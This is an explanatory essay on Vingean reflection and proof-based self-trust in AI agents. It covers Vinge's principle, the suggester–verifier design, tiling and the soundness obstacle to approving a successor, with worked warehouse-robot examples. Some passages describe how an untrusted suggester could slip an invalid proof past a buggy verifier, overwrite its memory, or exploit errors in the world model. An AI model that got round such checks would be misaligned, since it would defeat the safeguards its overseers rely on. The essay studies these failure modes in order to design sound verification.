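# Vingean reflection: why an agent that acts on proofs of safety cannot vouch for its successor

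## What it takes to trust a more capable successor

Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent that is more capable than the reasoner, so the reasoner cannot predict its particular actions. Often that agent is a future version of the reasoner. In the theory of artificial agents, the topic comes up as soon as a program can rewrite its own code or write another program to carry on its work. The successor is the agent that will act next, whether it is a new program or a changed version of the old one. Before creating the successor, the present agent has to judge whether it will act well. If the successor is an improvement, it will find actions that the present agent would not have thought of.

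The name Vingean reflection comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He once tried to write a story about a mind greater than the human one, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, opens with Vinge's account of this. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge quoted I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would be the last invention we needed to make if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the principle below after Vinge in 2013. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) made Vingean reflection one of six topics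 in the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. The fullest statement of the topic is *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), a technical report. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, lists it as the fourth of six reports explaining the agenda. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites this work among earlier studies of how an agent might safely delegate to something more capable.

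### Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat reigning world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, illustrates why. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as it did. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including the people who built it, cannot predict its move in every position.

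The principle applies only to complicated domains. Most adults know how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can outplay them at it. Even in complicated domains, a weaker player can predict some moves. A club player will often see that a grandmaster has to take back a piece, but cannot know the grandmaster's whole policy, meaning the rule that fixes a move for every position.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could find Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program by hand. This is true, so the principle has to be about what a reasoner can work out with the time and computing power it has. Someone who worked through the program would be running the strong player very slowly, rather than predicting it as a weak player. This method is even less help to an agent deciding whether to switch on its successor. The successor will only have to think about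 the situations it actually meets, but an agent that wanted to know the successor's whole policy in advance would have to do the successor's thinking for every situation that might arise.

Even so, people can be confident about results. Deep Blue's programmers chose to run it without knowing its moves or Kasparov's replies. They knew how it searched through the tree of possible continuations and chose among them. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, this gave them an abstract but well-justified belief that the program was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end.

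Arbital's discussion uses an imaginary opponent to show how little such a belief can depend on predictions about moves. For each position, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If you have no idea and there are twenty legal moves, each gets 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. On any single turn your forecast is the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that the move is good for a reason you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one. Since your move forecasts are identical, your forecast of the result must come from what you know about how each program selects its moves.

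An agent about to hand over to a successor needs much more of this kind of knowledge than Deep Blue's programmers had. Chess has a goal that anyone can write down exactly, and an error could at worst lose a match. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone, which engineers might verify to obey fixed rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run an entire war and will come up with strategies nobody foresaw. They add that if a system becomes superintelligent by modifying itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on whether the original agent reasoned correctly about the modifications. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the same worry in terms of power. The first agent has all the power because it decides exactly what to build, but in another sense the successor has all of it because it is so much more intelligent.

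An agent can face this problem without rewriting itself. According to Arbital, an agent deciding whether to think for another minute is already engaged in Vingean reflection. It has to expect the extra thinking to help without knowing what the thoughts will be, since if it already knew them it would not need to think further.

### Why expected utility leaves the problem out

The usual model of a rational agent is the maximiser of expected utility. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action for which the average of these numbers, weighted by probability, is highest. For the action of building a successor, a simple version of the sum would be

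EU(build) = Σ P(o) · U(o, π(o)),

where o runs over the observations that the successor might make, P(o) is the probability of each, π(o) is the action that the successor takes in response, and U is the utility of the result.

The problem is with π(o). The successor is a program, and the agent that builds it has the code. What a program does with a given input follows logically from its code. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, which assumes that the reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, an assumption called logical omniscience. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box that contains a complicated Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. A probabilistic reasoner may be unsure which machine is in the box. But once it knows the machine, the theory assumes it also knows which chute the ball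 will come out of, even if tracing the ball's path would take a real reasoner a year.

An agent with logical omniscience can be unsure which observation o the successor will make, but not how the successor would respond, because it knows the complete table of π before the successor runs. In this model a successor may have better information than its builder, or greater physical strength, but it cannot be better at thinking. The model also rules out the chess player who is unsure of Deep Blue's moves but sure of losing. Backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first, has the same defect, since it evaluates the smarter agent by checking what that agent would do. This is why the abstract of the 2015 report, as MIRI printed it, states that expected utility maximisation fails to reflect Vinge's principle.

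The objection is to the model, not to the aim of maximising expected utility. A theory that let an agent be reasonably unsure about the output of a program whose code it knows would fix the model's underlying problem. Soares and Fallenstein call this logical uncertainty and list it as a separate open problem. They considered none of the proposals available at the time fully satisfactory.

### Why proofs

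Formal proof offered another approach, because a proof can settle infinitely many cases without checking any of them. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even. Anyone who follows this proof knows that 7,919² + 7,919 is even without doing the multiplication.

You can prove that a program's output has some property without knowing what the output will be. Suppose a program runs an arbitrarily sophisticated search, arrives at some whole number, and prints twice that number. You may have no idea what it will print, but you can prove that the result will be even by reading only the last line. An agent could in principle reason about its successor in the same way, and prove from the code that whatever the successor observes, any action it then takes is safe. Arbital turns Vinge's principle into a rule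 about quantifiers, which are logical expressions such as "for every" and "there is". The successor's observations, internal states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, so that the agent never has to name or predict a particular action.

There was also a practical reason. People often use formal logic when they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an artificial agent might do the same before making a dangerous change to itself, even if most of its everyday reasoning were less formal.

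Proponents of this model concede that it is unrealistic. In the abstract of the 2015 report, they call it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defend the approach as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, had been more specific. They grant that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code, and they expect many of the difficulties it reveals to have counterparts in frameworks without proofs. The point about source code is easy to accept, but the expectation about other frameworks is a conjecture, for which they could cite one system that used probabilities in place of proofs and ran into nearly the same trouble. The paper's own design,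 in which an untrusted component proposes actions and a simple trusted one checks the accompanying proofs, is best read as a test case for abstract trust rather than as a blueprint for a machine.

### Theories, proofs and truth

The argument about successors turns on a few terms from logic, and all of them have small examples in arithmetic.

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements. In Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, the language has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the next number after", so 1 is written S(0) and 2 is written S(S(0)). Two of the axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y).

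A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The proof of 1 + 1 = 2 starts from the second axiom, which gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0). The first axiom gives S(0) + 0 = S(0). Substitution then gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), which is 1 + 1 = 2. A machine can check every step by comparing symbols, even in a proof that took a genius to find. Work on Vingean reflection usually uses a stronger theory than arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for nearly all the work mathematicians do.

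The notation □φ stands for the statement that the theory proves φ, where φ may be any sentence of its language. For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true because the proof above exists. This statement is about a list of symbols, whereas 1 + 1 = 2 is about numbers. But a list of symbols can be encoded as a number, as a text file is on a computer, so a theory of arithmetic can express □φ in its own language and thus contain statements about its own proofs. When more than one theory is involved, a subscript on the box shows which one is meant.

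A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Peano arithmetic becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom "every number is twice some number", because it already proves that 1 is not twice any whole number. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1, so a theory that contains arithmetic is consistent exactly when □(0 = 1) is false.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Take the axiom "every number is twice some number" again, this time as a theory's only axiom. The theory is consistent, because the axiom is true of fractions, since any fraction can be halved, and an axiom that is true of something cannot lead to a contradiction. But it is unsound as a theory of whole numbers, since 3 is not twice any whole number. Every sound theory is consistent, because no contradiction is true. An agent that acts on proofs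 of safety needs its theory to be sound, at least for the statements about safety that it acts on. If the theory were only consistent, the agent could prove that a disastrous action is safe, as long as it could not also prove the opposite.

### Tiling

An agent design tiles if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, so that it repeats across generations like tiles across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) applies the word more broadly to any property that agents maintain over time. For example, suppose each version of the earlier program that prints doubled numbers may rewrite its search freely but keeps the last line and requires its successor to do the same. Then the property of printing only even numbers tiles.

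Tiling is a modest requirement. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving agent to change itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture alone most of the time. An agent that could not approve even a copy of itself with a faster search would have to stop improving or give up the standard by which it had approved earlier changes. But tiling does not guarantee good behaviour, because a harmful design can reproduce itself as faithfully as a harmless one. An agent that approves every change also tiles, since it will approve copies of itself. Proof-based agents therefore need to be able to approve their own kind and to have a good reason for doing so.

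An agent that reasons in a consistent formal theory cannot complete the obvious argument for trusting a successor that uses the same theory, which is that the successor reasons much as the agent does and the agent's reasoning is sound. The obstacle is a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Soares and Fallenstein would like an agent to be able to argue this way, and the argument seems harmless when people make it about colleagues with the same training.

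## How the suggester and the verifier choose an action

In Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 model, the agent makes a single decision. It receives one observation, o, and then takes one action, a, each from a finite list of possibilities. That decision can include rewriting itself, because an action covers everything the agent settles at that moment, including the state in which it leaves its own memory and code. Moving a robot arm is one action, and moving the arm while installing a new program is another. Leaving the code untouched is also a choice about which program will run next, and the model treats it the same way as a rewrite.

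The agent starts with a fallback policy, written π_fb, which names a default action π_fb(o) for each observation. A capable but untrusted program, the suggester, looks for something better than the default. A much simpler program, the verifier, checks what the suggester produces. The decision then runs as follows:

1. The agent observes o and looks up the fallback action π_fb(o).
2. The suggester runs on o. It returns either an error or an action a with a purported proof, in a theory T such as ZFC, of the sentence EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).
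3. The verifier checks that each line of the proof follows from T's axioms and rules, and that the last line is exactly this sentence.
4. If the proof passes, the agent takes a. If it fails, or if the suggester returned an error, the agent takes π_fb(o).

EU(o, a) is the expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, of taking action a after observing o. The sentence in step 2 is called the target theorem, and an action that satisfies it counts as safe. Schmidhuber (2003) introduced the term in *Gödel Machines*, which describes a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. In his main version, the rewrite must have strictly higher utility than carrying on unchanged, but he also offered a relaxed version in which it must only not make things worse. Fallenstein and Soares use the relaxed comparison, so an action as good as the fallback can pass.

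The target theorem names the particular observation and action, so the verifier rejects a valid proof that 1 + 1 = 2, or a proof that action a would be safe after some other observation. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) gives the whole procedure in three lines of pseudocode, in which the verifier receives the observation, the default, the proposed command and the proof.

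This division of labour works because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication, no matter who suggested the factors or how they found them. Similarly, the suggester may use guesswork, learned habits or an enormous search, and the verifier still only has to compare symbols to check the resulting proof.

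Fallenstein and Soares connect the two halves of the design to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted advanced AI to be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the agent beneficial. To keep it from being destructive, they propose starting from a fallback of "do nothing", which is unlikely to destroy the world, though it won't solve any of the world's problems. Doing nothing is a poor default for an aircraft in flight, but π_fb gives a separate default for each observation, so the programmers could have the aircraft hold a steady course in the air and stay parked on the ground.

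"Safe" therefore has a narrow meaning here. If the fallback is worth 0.05, an action worth 0.06 is safe, however bad both may be. The comparison uses expected utility, so a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst is worth 0.60. It counts as safe against a fallback that yields 0.50 for certain. Someone who wants to forbid such gambles has to choose utilities that rule them out or require a different theorem. Kumar and Fallenstein mention one possible requirement, that a particular robot not be destroyed.

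### Four proposals and what happens to them

Suppose the agent has made its observation and the fallback action is worth 0.50. The table follows four things the suggester might return.

| The suggester returns | Expected utility of the proposal | Proof | The agent takes | Expected utility of the action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.62 | valid | Action A | 0.62 |
| Action B | 0.70 | faulty | the fallback | 0.50 |
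| Action C | 0.30 | no valid proof exists if T is sound | the fallback | 0.50 |
| An error | – | – | the fallback | 0.50 |

Action B is the best option, but the agent rejects it because one step in its proof does not follow. The verifier has no access to the figure 0.70 and cannot accept an action with a flawed proof, however good the action is. If the suggester had found a correct proof, the verifier would have accepted B.

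For action C, the target theorem is that 0.30 is at least 0.50. This is false, and a sound theory proves nothing false, so the suggester cannot produce a valid proof, however clever it is. If T could not prove what the two values are, consistency alone would not rule out such a proof, because T might prove that C is safe without also proving that C is worse than the fallback.

If the suggester offers action A with a valid proof, the agent takes A, even if a valid proof exists for a better action B. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, calls such agents "meliorizing" because they undertake only to improve on a default.

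The verifier will never accept some safe actions, because T contains no proof that they are safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed formal system leaves some safe behaviours uncertified once the length of their shortest description passes a certain threshold. The paper recommends attaching a separate proof to each case. The suggester already does this, but the limit remains because every proof must be in the same theory T. Each time this happens, the agent loses the benefit of the safe action and falls back on π_fb(o), doing as well as it would have done without a suggester.

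### Expected utility as a definition

The numbers in the table are there for the reader, and the agent never calculates them. In the model, EU contains essentially everything the agent believes about its environment, so computing EU(o, a) could mean working through every way the world might respond to a. Fallenstein and Soares require the suggester and the fallback policy to be programs that run, but for EU they require only that the agent has a definition in the language of set theory.

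It can be easy to prove things about a well-defined number even when nobody can calculate it. Let N be the number of primes with exactly 1,000 digits. Nobody could count them one by one, but N must be smaller than the number of odd numbers with 1,000 digits, because every prime of that size is odd and some odd numbers of that size, such as those ending in 5, are not prime. Target theorems are comparisons of this kind. Schmidhuber points out that a proof only has to establish whether changing or not changing has the higher utility, without computing either one. His example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine. Making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so it may be easy to prove the change worthwhile without calculating the gain.

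Soares spells out what is being compared. In his version the agent's choice is a variable A in a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which. The target theorem becomes

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))].

The left side is the expected utility if the agent observes o and an intervention, written "do", sets its choice to a. The right side is the same quantity for the fallback. The intervention changes A and whatever depends on it but leaves everything earlier as it was. The agent is a fixed program and will take only one of the two actions, so at least one side of the inequality describes something that will not happen. The model therefore has to include what would have followed if it had.

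### The argument for the design

Fallenstein and Soares argue that an agent built this way never does worse than its fallback policy, as measured by EU. Write π(o) for the action that the whole procedure ends up taking after observation o. The claim is that for every o,

EU(o, π(o)) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

If the agent takes the fallback action, the two sides of the inequality are equal and the claim holds trivially. Otherwise, the agent takes an action a from the suggester. The verifier accepts an action only with a valid proof, so T proves that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)). We believe that whatever T proves is true, so a is at least as good as the fallback and the claim holds.

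The verifier confirms only that T proves that the action a is safe, which is a fact about a list of symbols. To conclude that a is in fact safe, the designers must also believe that T's theorems are true. This is the only step that uses that belief, and the designers take it themselves, reasoning about T from outside it in ordinary mathematical English.

Mathematicians routinely go from "ZFC proves φ" to "φ", usually without noticing the step, but it has to be made explicit for a machine. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) carries out the same step for higher-order logic, the formal system behind several proof-checking programs. It relies on a soundness theorem, which states that every statement the logic proves is true in all of its models. Using the theorem requires an assumption that the logic cannot prove, roughly that a large enough universe of sets exists,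 so anyone who doubts the assumption has no reason to accept the result.

The argument does not depend on how the suggester works. It would hold even if the suggester proposed actions at random or were written by an enemy, because a bad action would still need a proof, and a sound T contains no such proof. The argument also covers every observation without predicting any action, as Vinge's principle requires, so the designers can be confident in an agent whose suggester is much more capable than they are.

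### When the model of the world is wrong

Everything so far has measured actions by EU, a definition that somebody wrote. A sound theory proves only true statements about EU as defined, but the verifier cannot check whether that definition fits the world.

Take a robot in a warehouse, waiting with a parcel at a closed door. Its fallback is to wait for a signal that the corridor beyond is clear. The parcel will then be late, which is worth 0.50. The suggester proposes driving through at full speed. If the corridor is empty, the parcel arrives on time, worth 0.90. If someone is standing there, the robot hits them, worth 0. The robot's model puts the chance of a person in the corridor at 2%, so

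EU(drive) = 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.882.

This is more than 0.50. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic, the verifier accepts it, and the robot drives. But the warehouse has since changed its shifts, and someone is now in the corridor 60% of the time at this hour. The true expected utility of driving is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, so the robot should have waited. The proof was valid and the axioms of set theory held. The theorem was true of the function the programmers had defined, but the robot hurt somebody because that function described last year's warehouse.

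A model can be inaccurate and still be good enough. Driving beats waiting as long as the chance of meeting someone is below 4/9, or about 44%. If the true chance were 30%, the model's estimate of 2% would be badly wrong, but the robot would still correctly rank driving above waiting. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes a general framework for AI systems with proofs of safety, similarly notes that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the safety requirement and on how people use the system.

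Errors in the utilities are harder to correct through learning. Suppose the programmers had scored only the delivery, so that a parcel on time was worth 0.90 whether or not the robot hit anyone. Driving would then be worth 0.90 however likely the robot was to hit someone, and better knowledge of the shifts would not help. Kumar and Fallenstein concede that proofs about AI systems are premature while it is unclear what those systems should be required to do.

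A powerful suggester adds to the danger. If the model overrates one action in a thousand, an agent that picks actions at random will seldom choose such an action. A suggester that searches for actions with high expected utility is much more likely to find one, because the error raises the action's estimated utility. The proof requirement doesn't prevent this, because the suggester can correctly prove that the model rates the action highly.

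The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the framework of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. The speaker would rather work on threat modelling, which means listing directly what might go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that accurate data about starting conditions would be very hard to get. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that relies on formal methods, also warns that all its guarantees hold in the ideal model and apply to reality only as far as the model describes it well.

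This objection seems right for a robot among people, where a proof of safety is about as reliable as the model behind it. The objection is weaker when the model is of a program, because the code describes the program more exactly than anyone can describe a corridor.

Even then, the program has to run on a physical machine. Soares considers an agent that tries to install a program but may fail because of cosmic rays, unexpected faults or other agents who want to install something else. He proposes making the agent prove that the attempt is worthwhile after accounting for possible failure. If a successful installation is worth 0.62 and a failed one is worth 0.10, an attempt with a 20% chance of failure is worth 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.516, slightly more than a fallback worth 0.50. With a 25% chance of failure, the attempt is worth 0.49, and the target theorem is false. So the agent's decision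 may depend on a failure rate that engineers have to measure because it can't be derived from logic alone.

An agent could also watch for signs that its model is wrong. A robot that expects to meet someone on 2% of its trips but meets people on six of the first ten has good reason to distrust its model and go back to waiting. Monitoring helps only if the agent can detect the error before it causes harm, and the first surprising observation might be a collision.

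### Trusting the checker

The argument for the design also assumes that the verifier accepts valid proofs and nothing else. Suppose the verifier lets a proof cancel a common factor from both sides of an equation without checking that the factor is nonzero. The suggester could start from the true equation 0 × 0.30 = 0 × 0.50, cancel the zeros, and obtain 0.30 = 0.50. This implies 0.30 ≥ 0.50, so the verifier would approve action C from the table, even if T is sound and the model of the world is exact. A suggester that searches for whatever the verifier will accept could find this gap without intending to cheat, since an invalid proof is often shorter than a valid one.

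Harrison (2005), in *Verifying the Verifier*, distinguished two main ways to make a proof-checking program trustworthy. One is to prove the program's code correct. The other is to make every proof depend only on a critical part, called the kernel, that is small enough for people to examine thoroughly. In the first approach, a program (possibly the same one) has to check the proof about the code, so some program has to be trusted first, and a small kernel is a reasonable choice. The suggester–verifier design applies the same idea by leaving all the intelligence in the suggester, which nobody needs to trust.

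The suggester and the verifier still have to share a machine. Kumar and Fallenstein's implementation splices the suggester's code into the program that contains the verifier. If a suggester in such a program could write to the verifier's memory, it could make the verifier accept anything. If it ran forever, the agent would never reach even its fallback action. Neither can happen in the theoretical model, where the suggester is an algorithm that only takes an observation and returns an answer. On a real computer, a time limit and a barrier around the verifier's memory would have to prevent both failures, and people would have to trust these safeguards as much as the verifier itself.

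## How the agent would argue that its successor is safe

In the suggester–verifier design, installing a new program is an action like any other, so the agent does it only if the suggester proves the target theorem for it. That theorem compares expected utilities, and the expected utility of installing a program depends mostly on what the program does later. Ramana Kumar made this point in an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, where he described self-improvement as a parent agent turning itself into a child agent and counted whatever the parent's descendants do among the parent's effects on the world. The suggester therefore has to prove something about future choices, which a much more capable program may make.

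Fallenstein and Soares worked out in 2014 how such a proof would work. Suppose a warehouse robot is charging overnight, and its suggester proposes an action a, which is to install a new program with a better route planner. The new program is also a suggester–verifier agent, with its own suggester, fallback policy and theory for proofs. A prime marks whatever belongs to the successor, so its fallback policy is π′_fb, its theory is T′, and its overall policy is π′. If the present suggester cannot justify the installation, the robot takes its own fallback action π_fb(o), which is to stay on the charger and wait for instructions. Suppose this fallback action is worth 0.58.

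### What the installation is worth

Once the successor program is running, it will make some observation o′, with probability P′(o′), and respond with the action π′(o′), which has expected utility EU′(o′, π′(o′)). The proof begins with the premise that the sum of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities, is nearly the whole value of installing the program. The sum leaves out only the cases in which the successor never gets to observe and respond in the normal way.

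Such cases can arise because a real agent is part of its environment. Traditional models put the agent outside the world, so that observations come in, actions go out, and nothing else crosses the line. Fallenstein and Soares call this line the Cartesian boundary, after the idea that the mind is a non-physical substance outside the body. A real program runs on a computer that someone can unplug or alter. It might also spread itself over many computers, until no single machine plays the part of the agent. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already described agents that the environment computes and can modify. Fallenstein and Soares adapt their model and put every breakdown of the boundary into one extra case, with the symbol ∗. If P′(∗) is the probability of a breakdown and V∗ is the expected utility when one happens, the premise is

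(1) EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · V∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)),

where the sum runs over all the observations that the successor might make.

In the example, the chance of a breakdown is 0.1, and a breakdown is worth 0.5. Otherwise the robot will find the main corridor either open or blocked, with a probability of 0.45 each. Equation (1) then becomes

EU(o, a) = 0.05 + 0.45 × (value of the response to an open corridor) + 0.45 × (value of the response to a blocked one).

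The two values on the right are unknown because they depend on what the new program will decide. Some models would fill them in by assumption. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, assumes that its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, future versions are part of the world, so the agent has to establish how they will behave.

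### Starting from the new fallback

Although the parent cannot predict the new program's decisions, it can examine the program's fallback policy, which may be quite simple. So the argument first supposes, whether or not it is true, that the successor will take its fallback action whatever it observes. The premise is that the installation would even then be worth at least as much as the old fallback action:

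(2) P′(∗) · V∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

Say that the new program's fallback is to deliver by the slow route around the outside of the building. This is worth 0.6 whether the corridor is open or blocked. The left side is then

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.59,

which is slightly more than the 0.58 for staying on the charger.

Premise (2) can fail even if the new default is better than the old one when everything works. Suppose the new program made the robot more likely to crash, raising the chance of a breakdown to 0.3 and giving each observation a probability of 0.35. The slow route would still be worth 0.6, but the total would be 0.15 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.57, and the premise would fail.

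With the original figures, (1) and (2) would complete the proof if the successor always fell back, and the value of installing it would be exactly 0.59. But then the robot would never use a route that the better planner found, so there would be no reason to install it. The successor will sometimes do something other than its fallback, and the figure of 0.59 does not cover what happens when it does not fall back. The table shows what could happen on those occasions.

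| What the successor does | Value if the corridor is open | Value if it is blocked | Value of installing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always falls back | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Finds a better route through the open corridor | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Takes a slightly worse route through the open corridor | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.5765 |
| Causes the worst outcome in the open corridor | 0 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Does better in one case and worse in the other | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.635 |

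Even the slightly worse route brings the total below 0.58, so the robot should not install a program that would take it. A good fallback policy does not protect the robot if the successor departs from that policy and does worse.

### What the successor must never do

The remaining premise rules out such departures. For every observation, the successor's action must be at least as good as its own fallback action would have been:

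(3) for every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)).

If T proves all three premises, the target theorem follows. Premise (1) says that the value of the installation is a sum over the successor's actual responses, weighted by probability. Replacing each response with the fallback action can only lower that sum or leave it unchanged, because of (3) and because no probability is negative. The new sum is still at least the value of the old fallback action, by (2). In the example, the installation is worth at least 0.59, which is more than 0.58, so the verifier can approve it.

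Premise (3) is stronger than the target theorem needs, as the last row of the table shows. A successor that gains 0.20 in one corridor and loses 0.10 in the other is still worth installing. But to prove that, the parent would have to know roughly how large the gain and the loss will be, and therefore a good deal about the successor's particular actions. Premise (3) sets the same simple condition for every observation, and the parent may be able to prove that the successor meets it without knowing any action the successor will take, as Vinge's principle requires.

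### Reading the successor's code

The parent already has a reason to believe (3). Its successor shares its design, and the designers have argued that an agent of this design never does worse than its fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares want the parent to justify its successor by the same argument, but the parent has to write the argument out as a formal proof in T.

Let Safe(o′, a′) stand for the inequality EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)). This is the target theorem that the successor's own suggester will have to prove before the successor takes action a′ after observing o′. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove in T that

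(4) for every o′, either π′(o′) = π′_fb(o′), or T′ proves Safe(o′, π′(o′)).

This is an ordinary fact about a program. To prove it, the parent has to understand the successor's verifier and the few lines of code around it, but not the new suggester.

The successor must also measure its actions by the same function EU′ that the parent uses in equation (1). Suppose the new program instead demanded proofs that its actions would save battery power. Even if its proofs were valid and its theorems true, they would not show that the robot would deliver parcels as well as its fallback policy would.

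If the successor falls back, the two sides of the inequality in (3) are equal, so (3) holds for that observation. If the successor takes a suggested action, (3) requires Safe(o′, π′(o′)), but (4) establishes only that T′ proves Safe(o′, π′(o′)).

### From "proven safe" to "safe"

Suppose the robot wakes to a blocked corridor, and the new program sends it through the loading bay. The parent can know in advance that the program will do this only if there is a proof in T′ that the loading bay is at least as good as the slow route. To finish its own proof, the parent has to conclude that the loading bay really is at least as good. For this it needs the soundness schema for T′, and it needs to be able to prove the relevant part of that schema in T:

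(5) for every o′ and a′, if T′ proves Safe(o′, a′), then Safe(o′, a′).

For any observation o′, either the successor falls back, and its action is exactly as good as the fallback, or T′ proves that its action is safe, and by (5) the action is safe. So (3) holds for every observation, and together with (1) and (2) it gives the target theorem. Kumar and Fallenstein give this argument in three lines and mark the step from a proof of safety to actual safety as the problematic one.

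The words "for every" in (5) matter because the parent doesn't know which action the successor will choose. With two possible observations and fifty actions, the parent could list a hundred statements, beginning with "if T′ proves that action 1 is safe after observation 1, then it is". Fallenstein and Soares instead number the observations and actions, so one sentence with variables covers them all. Fallenstein and Kumar call this a uniform reflection principle, and one such sentence can cover infinitely many statements. Inside the part about provability, the variables stand for particular numbers written out in full. The successor's proof will be about, say, action 17 after observation 2, not about "whatever the successor does".

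Fallenstein and Soares separate the assumptions in the same way, treating (1) and (2) as assumptions about the environment. Engineers could support these by measuring how often the corridor is blocked or how often an installation fails. Assumption (4) is a fact about the new program's code, and tidier code would make it easier to prove. But whether T can prove the soundness schema for T′ depends only on the two theories, so a better map of the warehouse, a more reliable computer or a more careful programmer would not help.

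This step requires more than trust in the proof checker. Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the difference with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. In the simplest arrangement, the system accepts an update only with a proof that the new version will keep the file safe until the next replacement. It also checks that the update leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged. Verifying this system requires knowing both that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. A perfect checker guarantees only the first, because it would still accept a valid proof of a false statement if the theory contained one.

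In that arrangement, people have to establish the two facts only once, because no update can change the checker or the rest of the replacement mechanism. Fallenstein and Kumar find the problem harder if updates may change that mechanism too. A later version might then approve its own successors in a new way, so the original proof has to cover those approvals as well. The robot is in a similar position. People outside the system can be convinced that T is sound, but the robot cannot use their conviction as a step in its proof.

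### Why the parent cannot just run the successor

With only two possible observations, the parent could avoid the soundness schema by running the new program on each one, "corridor open" and "corridor blocked", and waiting each time for an action and its proof. If T′ is the same theory as T, each proof is already a proof in T, so the parent can copy the lines into its own proof and conclude that the particular action is safe. Because it has the proofs themselves, it never has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable.

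So the parent needs the schema only for proofs it hasn't seen. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, similarly distinguishes between accepting another agent's judgement that one particular action is permissible and delegating to that agent, which requires affirming in advance every such judgement it might make. Weaver applies this to a machine that wants to rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. Before doing so, the machine would want to be sure that any theorem it proves afterwards will be true.

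To simulate its successor, the parent would have to judge each of the successor's actions individually, which Vinge's principle rules out when the successor is more capable than the parent. A parent that could do this would have a complete list of observations and good responses, so it could install the list and would not need the new program. Kumar and Fallenstein describe the difficulty in computing terms, saying that a self-improving system has to reason about programs that it cannot run.

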